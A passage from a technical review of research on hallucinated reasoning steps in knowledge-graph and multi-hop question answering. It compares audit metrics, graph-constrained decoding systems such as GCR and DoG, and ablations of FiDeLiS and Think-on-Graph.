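| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

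The path score is an F1 with unusual ingredients. If V responses have a valid path, I have an invalid one, and N have none because the model refused or ignored the format, then

path score = 2V / (2V + 2I + N)

With 30 valid, 50 invalid and 20 missing paths, the score is 60/180, or 33%. A path that is missing because of a refusal or formatting error counts half as much against a model as an invalid path.

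The average gap between the answer score and the path score is 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. Since a valid path has to end at a correct answer, the gap roughly measures how many correct answers lack a valid path. On CWQ, these make up about a quarter of ChatGPT's correct answers and nearly two-thirds of Vicuna's. On GrailQA, they make up between 82% and 95% of every model's correct answers.

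Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning faithfulness widens as models grow. On GrailQA, the gap mostly widens in percentage points, but larger models also answer more questions correctly. As a proportion of correct answers, the gap is smallest for ChatGPT on both benchmarks, so these figures are weak evidence that larger models reason less faithfully.

The program also makes mistakes. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The program had passed 84% of the paths they considered valid, and they agreed with 95% of the paths it passed. Correcting for both rates would raise ChatGPT's path score from 37% to about 42% and shrink the gap from 13 points to about 8. The review did not cover GrailQA, where the very low path scores make it useful to know how often the matching failed. The program also assumes that each sentence corresponds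 to one triple and that the graph is complete.

The same models were much better at recognizing invalid paths. Nguyen and colleagues made invalid paths by swapping in random entities, shuffling the order of the triples, or borrowing a path from another question. They showed each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was valid. Without worked examples, accuracy on CWQ ranged from 75% for Qwen 7B to 93% for Vicuna, the model that wrote the fewest valid paths. This is encouraging for checks that use a model as the judge, but a random entity is probably easier to spot than a plausible mistake the model made itself.

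### Models given their sources

In principle, a model with the relevant facts in its prompt should invent fewer. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of this setting with elementary science. The task was to prove a goal statement from supplied premises, some of them irrelevant. An end-to-end model read the premises and the goal and wrote the whole proof at once. The alternative, SCSearch, built the proof step by step. A search program picked two statements, a model wrote a conclusion from them, and the conclusion became available for later steps. Another model decided when a conclusion amounted to the goal.

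Neither system consulted an outside source, and SCSearch had no check that rejected bad steps. Instead, the model that wrote each conclusion received only two statements and not the goal, so it could not invent a step to reach that goal. It could still combine the statements badly. From the premises that earthquakes can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", it concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly.

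Three annotators judged 100 steps from each system without knowing which system had produced them. They found 82.3% of SCSearch's steps valid, compared with 65.0% for the end-to-end model. The full SCSearch was also trained on about 120,000 extra examples of single deductions. A version trained without these examples scored 74.0%, so only about half of the 17-point advantage can come from building the proof in steps.

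Assuming that errors are spread evenly over short and long proofs, Bostrom and colleagues estimate from these rates that 58% of SCSearch's proofs were free of errors, compared with 35% for the end-to-end model. But SCSearch reached only 53% of the provable goals, while the end-to-end model marked all of them as proved. Multiplying the two rates gives an error-free proof for about 31% of goals with SCSearch and 35% with the end-to-end model. The 53% figure somewhat understates SCSearch's coverage, because its test for reaching the goal was deliberately strict. Even so, SCSearch's main advantage was that it left many goals unproved when the end-to-end model wrote faulty proofs for them.

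*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a more recent audit of ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Gemini and GPT families. The researchers gave the models passages from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, along with logic questions from two exam collections, and asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations. They call a step faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it or if the claims follow logically from that text. This definition is close to the earlier one of groundedness, but it also accepts valid deductions.

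People labelled 2,044 steps in 437 responses, with good agreement. They found 44% of the steps unfaithful on MuSiQue and 49% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with about 30% on the logic questions. About half of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose the responses on which three judge models disagreed most, so the test set overrepresents difficult cases and these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Across the full pool of 160,000 responses, the judges agreed unanimously on 79% of steps.

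The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, at least 97% of the errors the researchers classified involved mishandled evidence. Some steps added facts that no passage contained, and others contradicted a passage or attached a fact to the wrong person. In other cases, the model wrote that information was missing when it was there. Looking up individual triples could catch many of the invented or misattributed facts, but not the cases where a model overlooks a passage and stops, because those give no triple to look up.

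### Systems that look for their own evidence

Search agents can fail in additional ways because they choose their own sources during a run. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined 500 runs per benchmark of Search-R1, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and search queries. Human reviewers assigned each run to one category, guided by labels that a language model had suggested.

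| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Runs with a correct answer | 56.2% | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Runs with no error | 45.2% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Runs that reasoned wrongly from an irrelevant document | 14.8% | 38.4% | 33.8% |
| Runs that made a claim without evidence | 13.0% | 14.8% | 21.6% |
| Correct answers reached without error | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |

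On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers followed a faulty run. The MuSiQue figure in the last row is based on only about 56 correct answers. Longer runs contained errors more often, as multiplying error rates would predict, but length cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly three times as many runs were free of errors on 2WikiMultihopQA as on MuSiQue, even though runs on the two datasets were almost equally long.

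The largest category on the two harder benchmarks is reasoning from an irrelevant document. In these runs, the search returned a document, but the model attributed to it a claim that the document did not support. Making a model search before each step would not prevent this unless something also compared the claim with the document.

Language models also hallucinate when they are given facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) annotated responses from three systems by hand: ToG; StructGPT, which alternates between reading facts from the graph and reasoning about them; and Readi, which writes a path and edits it when the graph does not match. The questions came from WebQSP, GrailQA and QALD-10, a smaller benchmark. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a hallucination,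 even though each system had put the triples it retrieved into the prompt.

In one of their examples, the question was which business conference the company PLS Inc sponsored. The retrieved triples listed PLS Inc as the sponsor of both MarketMakers and Dealmakers Expo. They also gave the type of MarketMakers as "business conference", which made it the right answer. The model chose Dealmakers Expo, saying "it sounds like a business-focused event". A lookup would pass the step from PLS Inc to Dealmakers Expo because that triple is in the graph. To catch the mistake, a check would have to require a second triple giving the event's type, or detect that the model was guessing from a name.

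Zhu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if at least one of its factual statements contradicts, or is not supported by, objective facts or the retrieved triples. Two annotators labelled each response, consulting sources such as Wikidata when necessary, and a third expert settled disagreements. The sample left out invalid responses and those with very large sets of triples, so the rate across all responses might be different.

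A response can also be marked wrong without containing a hallucination. Zhu and colleagues measured the three systems' accuracy on the same benchmarks using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over the nine combinations of system and benchmark, about 39% of the answers did not exactly match the reference. If the annotated responses came from the same runs, at least roughly one response in ten failed the match without containing a hallucination. Some of these were presumably correct answers in different words, and others may have been accurate statements that did not answer the question. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose by about 5 to 15 points in every combination, so a rate from the small model should not be generalized to all graph systems.

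### Why the rates are hard to compare

The 33% for RoG is a share of steps, while the 29.65% for the three graph systems is a share of responses, so the similar figures don't imply similar error rates per step. If every response had three steps and errors were independent, an error rate of 29.65% per response would correspond to only 11% per step.

The studies also disagree about what counts as an error. Luo, Li and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a question asking for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT named the St. Louis Cardinals and then Sportsman's Park, but the reference answer is Busch Stadium, which RoG found in Freebase. The Cardinals did play at Sportsman's Park in 1946, so ChatGPT's answer is correct on a reasonable reading of the question.

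*StepGap* (2026) requires the evidence gathered up to a step to entail that step's claim, so a lucky guess would fail even if a later search confirmed it. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a Knowledge Grounded Rate, which scores where the final answer came from and ignores individual steps. An answer gets the most credit if a query to the graph produced it, less if the model had to choose among the graph's results, and least if it came from the model's memory.

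Suppose someone asks a system what currency is used where Billy Giles died, and it answers in three steps: "Giles died in Belfast", "Belfast is a port" and "Belfast uses the pound sterling". The source contains the first and third facts but not the second.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Validity ratio (Sui and colleagues) | 2 of 3 steps valid |
| Faithful steps (Pham and colleagues) | 2 of 3 steps faithful |
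| Valid path (Nguyen and colleagues) | the whole path is invalid |
| Hallucinated response (Zhu and colleagues) | unclear, because the port is a fact but is not in the retrieved triples |
| Knowledge Grounded Rate | highest credit, if a graph query produced "pound sterling" |

These totals also include many errors that checking facts cannot fix. In Jeon and colleagues' audit, 22% of the MuSiQue runs failed because the agent repeated unsuccessful searches, split the question wrongly or produced garbled output. A check could stop such a run, but it would not supply a better query. To separate these cases, an auditor needs to know what each hop should have produced. *Omanic* (2026) provides a benchmark for this purpose, with four-hop questions and a reference answer for every hop.

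The choice of auditor can matter as much as the definition. Jeon and colleagues compared several automatic checkers with the human labels. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini found 56% of the errors, and 83% of its flags were correct. Their own program, GraphRail, turns the question, documents and reasoning into triples and compares them. One version found 96% of the errors, but only 58% of its flags were correct. If these rates apply to the 500 HotpotQA runs, 55% of which people judged faulty, GPT-4.1-mini would flag about 37% of the runs and GraphRail about 91%.

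Even an accurate count of grounded steps does not show whether the model relied on them. *REALHOP* (2026) tests this by deleting the evidence for a step and asking the question again. A model can sometimes still answer correctly, which means it did not need that step, however well the source supported it.

None of these audits also ran the same model on the same questions with a check on every step. Bostrom and colleagues come closest, but their two systems differ in what the model sees as well as in how it builds the proof. An error rate is an upper limit on what a check could remove, and the actual benefit may be much smaller. For example, a check on each planned relation could bring RoG's 33% down to almost nothing, but RoG's search already discards those plans. The answers would improve only if the model, stopped at a bad relation, then found a useful path that its other two plans had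 missed.

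## Experiments that block invalid steps during generation

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this comparison. Their system, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), prevents a model from writing a path that is missing from the graph. They compared the model's answers and paths with and without this constraint.

### From graph paths to permitted tokens

GCR first collects every path of up to two hops from an entity in the question, using a subset of Freebase with about 8.3 million triples. It writes each path as a line of text, splits it into the model's tokens, and stores the results in a prefix tree. Lines that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they differ, so a program can look up which tokens may come next without searching the graph again.

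A small language model then writes a path along the branches of the tree. Once the path is complete, the constraint switches off and the model writes a tentative answer. For a question q, a path w made of tokens w₁, …, wₙ, and a tentative answer a, the score is

score(a, w) = P(a | q, w) × ∏ᵢ [ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ]

C is the factor introduced earlier, which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. It applies to the tokens of the path but not to those of the answer.

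GCR uses beam search, which extends several of the most probable sequences in parallel, to produce ten paths, each with a tentative answer. A general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then reads all ten and writes the final answer, again without constraints.

Luo and colleagues first tuned the small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 210,000 examples from the training questions of WebQSP and CWQ. Each example pairs a question with a shortest path in Freebase from an entity in the question to a correct answer. The shortest path does not always express what the question asks, so the model may also learn some paths that reach the answer by coincidence.

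The question about Niall Ferguson's wife shows the effect of the constraint. Without it, the model wrote "Niall Ferguson → children → Mabel Rose Ferguson → parents → Alyssa Mastromonaco", a path that doesn't exist in Freebase, and answered Mastromonaco. With the constraint, the model again chose "children" but could then name only a child listed in Freebase. It wrote "Thomas Ferguson", then "parents", then "Ayaan Hirsi Ali", which is the correct answer.

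The tree determined much of the second path. After the model has chosen an entity and a relation, it can only pick from the entities recorded for that pair, and sometimes there is just one. It can still choose the wrong relation, or the wrong entity where there are several. Freebase presumably lists Ferguson as Thomas's other parent, so the tree would also have permitted a path from Ferguson back to Ferguson.

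### Answers with and without the constraint

With the constraint, every path behind a correct answer was in the graph, on both WebQSP and CWQ. Without it, the hit rate on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of correct answers had a grounded path. On WebQSP, both the hit rate and the share of grounded paths fell. The model had the same tuning in both conditions, so training on 210,000 examples of Freebase paths did not by itself prevent it from generating paths outside Freebase.

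Two things could explain why the CWQ answers survived. The general model may have already known many of them. With no graph, ChatGPT answers 34.7% of CWQ questions correctly, and 56.0% when it writes several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The two-hop limit may also have excluded longer paths that some CWQ questions need, which would offset part of the benefit of blocking invented paths.

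A second removal experiment had a very different result on CWQ. Shen, Wang and Xia (2025), in *Reason-Align-Respond*, built a system (RAR) in which a model reasons freely in ordinary sentences, then writes a path of triples under a graph constraint, then answers. GPT-4o-mini combines the results of several attempts. Removing the constraint lowered RAR's F1 on CWQ from 84.8% to 48.9%. Even where the answer was correct, the paths had a hallucination rate of 44% without the constraint and zero with it.

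The rates of ungrounded paths in the two experiments are similar, 52% and 44%, but the effects on the answers differ. Part of the difference comes from the metrics, since GCR's hit rate is more lenient than F1. RAR also depends more on its triples. It turns a triple such as (US, borders, Mexico) into the query (US, borders, ?) to retrieve the other neighbors. If the model has made up the relation, this query presumably returns nothing, whereas the general model in GCR can ignore a bad path.

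### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues describe GCR as reasoning with zero hallucination, by which they mean that it generates only paths fully grounded in the graph. The 100% follows from the formula, which gives any path outside the tree a score of zero, so the measurement confirms only that the program works as designed.

Counting only correct answers does not affect that figure, because the paths behind wrong answers are also in the tree. It does affect the 48.1%, which excludes paths that led to wrong answers, such as the unconstrained path that ended at Alyssa Mastromonaco. If paths behind wrong answers are invented more often than those behind correct answers, the share of grounded paths across all answers would be lower than 48.1%.

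The guarantee also does not extend beyond the path. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, points out that the constraint does not apply to the tentative answers or to the step that combines them. The general model can misread the ten paths or answer from memory. With ChatGPT as the general model, the precision of GCR's final answers was 80.0% on WebQSP and 61.1% on CWQ.

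Luo and colleagues acknowledge that Freebase can be wrong or incomplete. They asked GCR who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph did not contain the actor, William Roache, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

### Grounded paths that do not help

Running GCR without tuning the small model gives the strongest evidence that grounding is not enough. The table gives hit rates on WebQSP. In every GCR row, ChatGPT wrote the final answer and all the paths were in Freebase.

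| System | Hit (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no graph | 55.5 |
| ChatGPT, no graph | 59.3 |
| GCR with Llama-3.1-8B, not tuned | 28.25 |
| GCR with Llama-3.1-70B, not tuned | 38.53 |
| GCR with Qwen2-0.5B, tuned | 87.48 |
| GCR with Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 92.74 |

ChatGPT scored about twice as high with no graph as it did after reading ten grounded paths from the untuned 8B model, probably because the irrelevant paths misled it. Worked examples in the prompt raised the 8B model's score only to 33.24%. A tuned model with half a billion parameters scored almost 49 points higher than an untuned one with 70 billion.

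An untuned model has learned little about how Freebase names its relations. It may put most of its probability on wording that the tree does not contain, and the constraint then forces it to use wording to which it gave low probability. This is an extreme case of the distortion from local filtering described earlier. Tuning trains the model to match relations to questions, but the training questions come from the same two benchmarks, so other kinds of questions might benefit less. Luo and colleagues did test the tuned model with other graphs. With ChatGPT as the general model, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions rose from 79% to 85%, but they used only 100 questions, so the six-point gain could be chance.

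Two other versions of GCR also use only grounded paths. In the first, Luo and colleagues skipped the small model and gave ChatGPT every path within two hops. F1 fell from 73.2% to 52.9% on WebQSP and from 60.9% to 37.5% on CWQ. ChatGPT did better with no graph, scoring 63.4% and 48.1% when it took the most common of several answers. In the second version, they kept the small model and accepted its tentative answers without a general model to sort them. Precision on CWQ was 32.8%, so about two-thirds of the answers were wrong even though each followed a real path.

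One of their failures shows how this happens. The question was which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, and the answer is South Brisbane. GCR went from Bligh to a government position she held, and from there to that office's jurisdiction, Queensland. Both hops are in Freebase, but they describe her office, not her electorate.

Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to rate how logically the paths connect questions to answers, and the average rating was 3.9 out of 5. They did not report a rating for unconstrained paths, so we cannot tell from this result whether the constraint affected coherence.

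### How far the paths reach

Luo and colleagues found that GCR performed better on WebQSP with a two-hop limit than with a limit of one, three or four hops. A larger tree contains more answers, but also more irrelevant paths for the model to choose from. Even the four-hop trees took up only about 7.5 MB, so storage was not the obstacle to a higher limit.

The Anna Bligh path also shows that two hops can state a single fact, because Freebase records a political office as a separate entity with its own holder, jurisdiction and dates.

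On CWQ, GCR's F1 was 64.5% for one-hop questions, 62.4% for two-hop questions and 43.8% for questions with three or more hops. RoG's F1 also fell as the number of hops rose, from 62.9% to 58.5% to 37.8%. Questions in the last group need more hops than GCR's paths can have. GCR may still have reached some of the answers because some CWQ questions name two entities, and the answer may be close to the second one. Otherwise, the small model or the general model must have supplied the answer from memory, without support from the grounded path.

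A stricter guarantee would cover the answers as well as the paths. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps enough paths that the resulting set of answers contains a correct one with a chosen probability. Like the conformal methods described earlier, it requires calibration questions that resemble the new one. It sets the threshold for whole paths because thresholds for each hop violate that requirement. Later hops may also be unable to correct an early mistake. If the first hop of "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" excludes Christopher Nolan, no later hop can reach his university.

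### Blocking errors or supplying facts

GCR's small model gets information from the graph only through the tree. The constraint therefore both blocks invented steps and gives the model facts it may not know. The removal experiment cannot separate these two effects.

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of blocking invalid steps. Its system, DoG, puts three worked examples and the question's graph in the prompt, with up to 120 triples for the Freebase questions. The model therefore has the facts whether or not the constraint is on, and it needs no tuning.

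DoG also rebuilds its constraint after every step. At first the model can write only triples that involve an entity in the question. Each triple it writes makes the neighboring triples available for later steps. Between triples, the model can comment freely on what it has found. A step may start from any entity that has already appeared, so the model can follow one branch and then go back to follow another, as it might when comparing two people. The table shows Hits@1 with the same prompt, without and with the constraint.

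| Model | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9 → 91.1 | 72.1 → 75.6 | 80.9 → 84.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 → 90.3 | 67.5 → 70.8 | 80.0 → 82.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.2 → 92.7 | 71.4 → 73.8 | 80.0 → 83.0 |

All nine scores rose, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Li and colleagues removed questions whose graph did not contain the reference answer, so these gains apply to questions that the graph can answer. This left 2,617 of the 3,531 questions in the full CWQ test set.

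They also compared the triples with the reference paths in 2WikiMultihopQA. Without the constraint, 11% to 20% of the triples were missing from the graph or unconnected to the earlier steps, and the constraint eliminated all of these. Agreement with the reference triples improved less consistently. On questions with more than two hops, F1 rose from 66.8% to 79.9% for Llama but only from 68.1% to 68.8% for Gemma, although 11% of Gemma's triples had been invalid without the constraint. The constraint mostly replaced Gemma's invalid triples with valid ones that were not in the reference path.

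Narrowing the graph helped more on CWQ than blocking invalid steps did. When Li and colleagues replaced the 120 triples with a smaller selection from a trained retriever, scores rose by another 7.5 to 10.7 points on CWQ but fell slightly on WebQSP. The retriever's training data included CWQ, so it had learned which triples are useful for such questions, much as GCR's small model had through tuning.

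*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) uses the constraint mainly for the second job, supplying facts. Its tree holds about 800 million facts from Wikidata. The model reasons in free text and writes "Fact:" when it needs evidence, which switches on the constraint until it has written one complete fact. Given the start of a fact about the film director Danny Boyle, a model would naturally continue with "born". The tree has no relation that begins this way, so the model writes "date of birth" instead. The constraint therefore blocks some continuations only because their wording does not match the graph.

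Pozzi and colleagues also gave the same models the same prompt without the constraint, so the models wrote the "facts" from memory. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they found no supporting fact. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, first without the constraint and then with it. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the coverage in the second column is accuracy divided by precision.

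| Benchmark | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 92 → 87 | 61.4 → 93.6 | 56.5 → 81.0 |
| Bank | 79 → 86 | 23.1 → 50.0 | 18.3 → 42.8 |
| WebQSP | 98 → 75 | 82.1 → 85.2 | 80.5 → 63.5 |
| Mintaka | 98 → 61 | 83.7 → 91.8 | 82.0 → 56.0 |

Bank is a private set of questions about company ownership, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Mintaka is a public set that includes counts and superlatives. On 2WikiMultihopQA and Bank, where the model had learned fewer of the answers in training, the constraint raised accuracy by 24.5 points. Where the model had already learned most of the answers, the constraint lowered accuracy by 17 to 26 points, mainly because the model answered fewer questions. Without the constraint, a model can invent evidence, so it rarely declines to answer.

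The rise in precision on WebQSP is too small to mean much, because Pozzi and colleagues used only 200 questions from each public benchmark. They also used a language model to judge whether the answers were correct. The large changes in accuracy are harder to dismiss, and the other three models they tested show the same pattern.

Some of the lost coverage comes from the tree, which requires the model to write each fact from left to right, so it must already know the first entity. Counting is also difficult. To say how many films Danny Boyle has directed, the model must write out every relevant fact and recognize when the list is complete. With the constraint, Llama answered only 14.3% of Mintaka's superlative questions correctly. In a test with a smaller model, the constraint added 1.3% to the time taken to generate 4,000 tokens.

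### Whether hard constraints harm reasoning

Studies of output formats have suggested that constraints make models reason worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive a condition under which this cannot happen. Suppose a model writes the correct answer s* with probability P(s*). Let Z(s*) be the product introduced earlier, which multiplies the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. If the constraint permits s*, then

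P_constrained(s*) = P(s*) / Z(s*) ≥ P(s*)

because Z(s*) is never greater than 1. The same algebra applies to a path. In the earlier example of the 7th Earl's grandfather, blocking invented names raises the probability of the right path only from 0.45 to 0.5, compared with 0.9 for discarding whole paths, so a constraint that does no harm can still be a poor choice.

The condition fails if the constraint excludes the correct path, because the probability of writing that path drops to zero. This happens when the path is too long for the tree or the graph lacks a fact. The inequality also does not account for correct answers that follow a wrong path. A model that writes the wrong step "Tampa" and then the correct answer "Mobile" gets credit for the answer, and blocking "Tampa" could in principle cause it to answer incorrectly.

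In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues traced most of the apparent harm to differences in prompts and formats. Models often did worse when they had to reason inside a structured format than when they reasoned freely. With the same prompt and format, enforcing a valid final answer helped. *The Format Tax* (2026) likewise attributes most of the loss to asking the model for a format, and finds only a small gap between constrained and unconstrained decoding under the same prompt.

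Constraining the reasoning itself, by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step", usually improved their performance on mathematics problems, but one model's score fell by 6.6% on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems. A fixed opening phrase restricts a model much less than GCR's tree of graph paths, so this result is weak evidence about GCR.

Prefix trees also work well on a simpler task. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) uses them to make models choose from a fixed list of labels, and reports that constrained decoding was the most accurate option in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B did best on all four datasets when it reasoned freely and then chose a label under the constraint.

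RAR also reasons freely before it generates the constrained path. When Shen and colleagues removed the free reasoning, precision on CWQ fell from 84.9% to 75.6%, while recall rose from 89.0% to 94.7%. The system found more of the correct answers but also accepted more wrong ones, even though the constraint still kept every path in the graph.

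## Ablations of systems that search a graph and check each step

GCR's constraint ensures that every path exists in the graph, but not that the path is relevant, as the untuned models showed. Graph-search systems ensure that paths exist in a simpler way. At each hop, a program lists facts from the graph and a language model picks among them, so the model cannot invent a step. In some of these systems, a model then judges whether the step makes sense and whether the path answers the question. Researchers estimate how much these judgments help through ablations, in which they remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does.

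### Think-on-Graph's sufficiency check

Many of these systems build on Think-on-Graph (ToG), which went from the Iranian rial to Iran and back in the earlier example. ToG starts at an entity in the question. The model reads the relations attached to that entity and keeps the few that look most relevant, then does the same with the entities they lead to. After each hop, the model assesses whether the collected facts are enough to answer the question. If not, it explores another hop, up to a fixed limit.

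The graph supplies the facts, but the language model itself decides when to stop searching. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProgRAG* that this self-check is unreliable and often ends the search too early or prolongs it unnecessarily.

### How FiDeLiS chooses and checks a step

Sui and colleagues designed FiDeLiS to search more cheaply than ToG and to stop at a better point. It requires no training. A language model first extracts keywords from the question and writes a rough plan, which serves as a hint later. A retrieval program, Path-RAG, uses the keywords to find similar entities and relations in the graph. It then scores each candidate step, made up of a relation r and the entity e that it leads to:

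S(r, e) = S₀(r, e) + α × max S₀(r′, e′)

S₀ is the relation's similarity to the question plus the entity's similarity to the question. A step's total score is its S₀ plus α times the highest S₀ among the steps available from e, the entity it reaches, so α sets how much this look-ahead counts. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and the search starts at the Iranian rial. The step "countries used, Iran" has an S₀ of 0.8 and leads to "form of government, Islamic republic", which has an S₀ of 1.1, so its total is 1.35. Another step with an S₀ of 0.9, whose best continuation has an S₀ of 0.2, totals only 1.0.

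The language model chooses from the best candidates. Like GCR, FiDeLiS uses beam search, but over whole steps instead of tokens.

The model also turns the question into a statement, such as "X is the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter". Two checks then apply to each candidate step t:

- local check = 1 if step t follows logically from steps 1 to t − 1, and 0 otherwise
- global check = 1 if steps 1 to t together imply the statement, and 0 otherwise

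A step that fails the local check drops out of the search. When a step passes both checks, the search stops.

The model makes both checks without looking anything up. The candidates come from the graph, so a path contains only real triples even if the model judges badly. A bad judgment can still discard a useful step or end the search in the wrong place.

Taken literally, the local check would reject nearly every useful hop, because a useful hop adds something new. For example, the 7th Earl's father being the 6th Earl does not imply that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. The model therefore presumably applies a looser standard than validity, closer to what Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence. "Mother, Elizabeth Brownlow" could easily meet that standard. The global check should then fail when the path reaches Sir John Brownlow, since he is not the paternal grandfather. But when the global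 check fails, the search continues without removing the path.

The checks also cannot recover a step that Path-RAG leaves off the list. On CWQ, Path-RAG retrieved 73% of the reference steps at a depth of one hop, 69% at two hops, and 63% at the greatest depth that Sui and colleagues measured.

### Where the search stops

The Iranian rial example shows how a better stopping decision can improve an answer. The full question is about the form of government in the country that uses the rial and was established in 1979. ToG found paths to "Islamic republic", "Theocracy" and "Unitary state", which are three of the five reference answers, but it continued each path back to Iran. FiDeLiS found the same three paths, stopped after the second hop, and gave all three answers.

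ToG needed to detect that it had already answered the question, and a lookup check does not test for that. FiDeLiS detected that it had the answer, but it collected no evidence about 1979, which a strict global check would have required. The missing evidence did not affect the answer here because the path led to only one country.

RoG and a GPT model with no graph both answered "Islamic republic", so they get the same Hits@1 credit as FiDeLiS. FiDeLiS gave three of the five correct answers, for an F1 of 0.75, while a system that gives only "Islamic republic" gets 0.33.

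The average path length suggests that stopping improves in other examples too. CR-LT, the third benchmark in the table, tests common-sense reasoning and facts about obscure entities.

| Average hops per path | WebQSP | CWQ | CR-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference paths | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| ToG | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| FiDeLiS | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

ToG's paths are longer on average than the reference paths on all three benchmarks. FiDeLiS comes closer to the reference length, but its CWQ paths are somewhat short, so it may stop too early on some questions. An average can also match the reference when a system stops too early on some questions and too late on others. FiDeLiS also differs from ToG in retrieval and planning, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

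### What the FiDeLiS ablation removed

Sui and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FiDeLiS one at a time, using GPT-3.5. They also compared its checks with two other ways of deciding when to stop. The table combines the two experiments and shows Hits@1 on WebQSP and CWQ and accuracy on CR-LT, all in percent.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ | CR-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FiDeLiS | 79.32 | 63.12 | 67.34 |
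| Without the plan | 76.23 | 60.14 | 64.13 |
| Without the local and global checks | 74.13 | 57.23 | 63.89 |
| With a simpler retriever | 72.35 | 57.11 | 59.78 |
| Without beam search | 60.35 | 49.78 | 61.87 |
| With ToG's sufficiency check | 74.13 | 57.23 | not reported |
| With stopping based on the model's probabilities | 73.47 | 54.78 | not reported |

The version reported without the checks scores 5.2 points lower on WebQSP and 5.9 lower on CWQ. Its scores are the same, to two decimal places, as those of the version with ToG's sufficiency check. Two different systems would be unlikely to match so closely on both benchmarks. A search needs some rule for stopping, so Sui and colleagues probably replaced their checks with ToG's and reported the same run in both tables. If so, the 5 to 6 points measure the advantage of their self-check over ToG's.

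The version that stops according to the model's probabilities is closer to having no judged check. Compared with that version, FiDeLiS's checks add 5.9 points on WebQSP and 8.3 on CWQ, while ToG's check adds only 0.7 and 2.5. Asking whether specific steps imply a specific statement therefore seems to work better than asking whether there is enough information. Most of the gain may also come from the local check, which ToG lacks. The ablation removed both checks together, so it cannot separate their effects.

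Because every version draws its steps from the graph, the ablation also does not measure a reduction in invented steps. The versions differ in which real facts the model follows and where it stops.

On WebQSP and CWQ, beam search matters much more than the checks. Without it, the system presumably follows a single path, so rejecting a wrong first hop doesn't help because there is no alternative to try. On WebQSP, retrieval also matters more than the checks. When Sui and colleagues replaced Path-RAG's comparison of meanings with BM25, which matches words, the score fell by 9 points to 70.34%.

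### A higher score with invalid steps

In the same paper, RoG beat FiDeLiS with GPT-3.5 on WebQSP, even though Sui and colleagues found in their audit that a third of RoG's generated steps were invalid. This result seems to count against checking.

| System | WebQSP, Hits@1 | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, Hits@1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 83.15 | 69.81 | 61.39 | 56.17 |
| ToG, GPT-3.5 | 75.13 | 72.32 | 57.59 | 56.96 |
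| FiDeLiS, GPT-3.5 | 79.32 | 76.78 | 63.12 | 61.78 |
| ToG, GPT-4 Turbo | 81.84 | 75.97 | 68.51 | 60.20 |
| FiDeLiS, GPT-4 Turbo | 84.39 | 78.32 | 71.47 | 64.32 |

RoG's lead does not show that invented steps are harmless, because its search discards plans that do not match Freebase and its model learned from the training questions of both benchmarks, whereas FiDeLiS had no training. RoG also does not lead on CWQ or in either F1 column. FiDeLiS's F1 on WebQSP is 7 points higher, probably because it finds more of the correct answers when a question has several.

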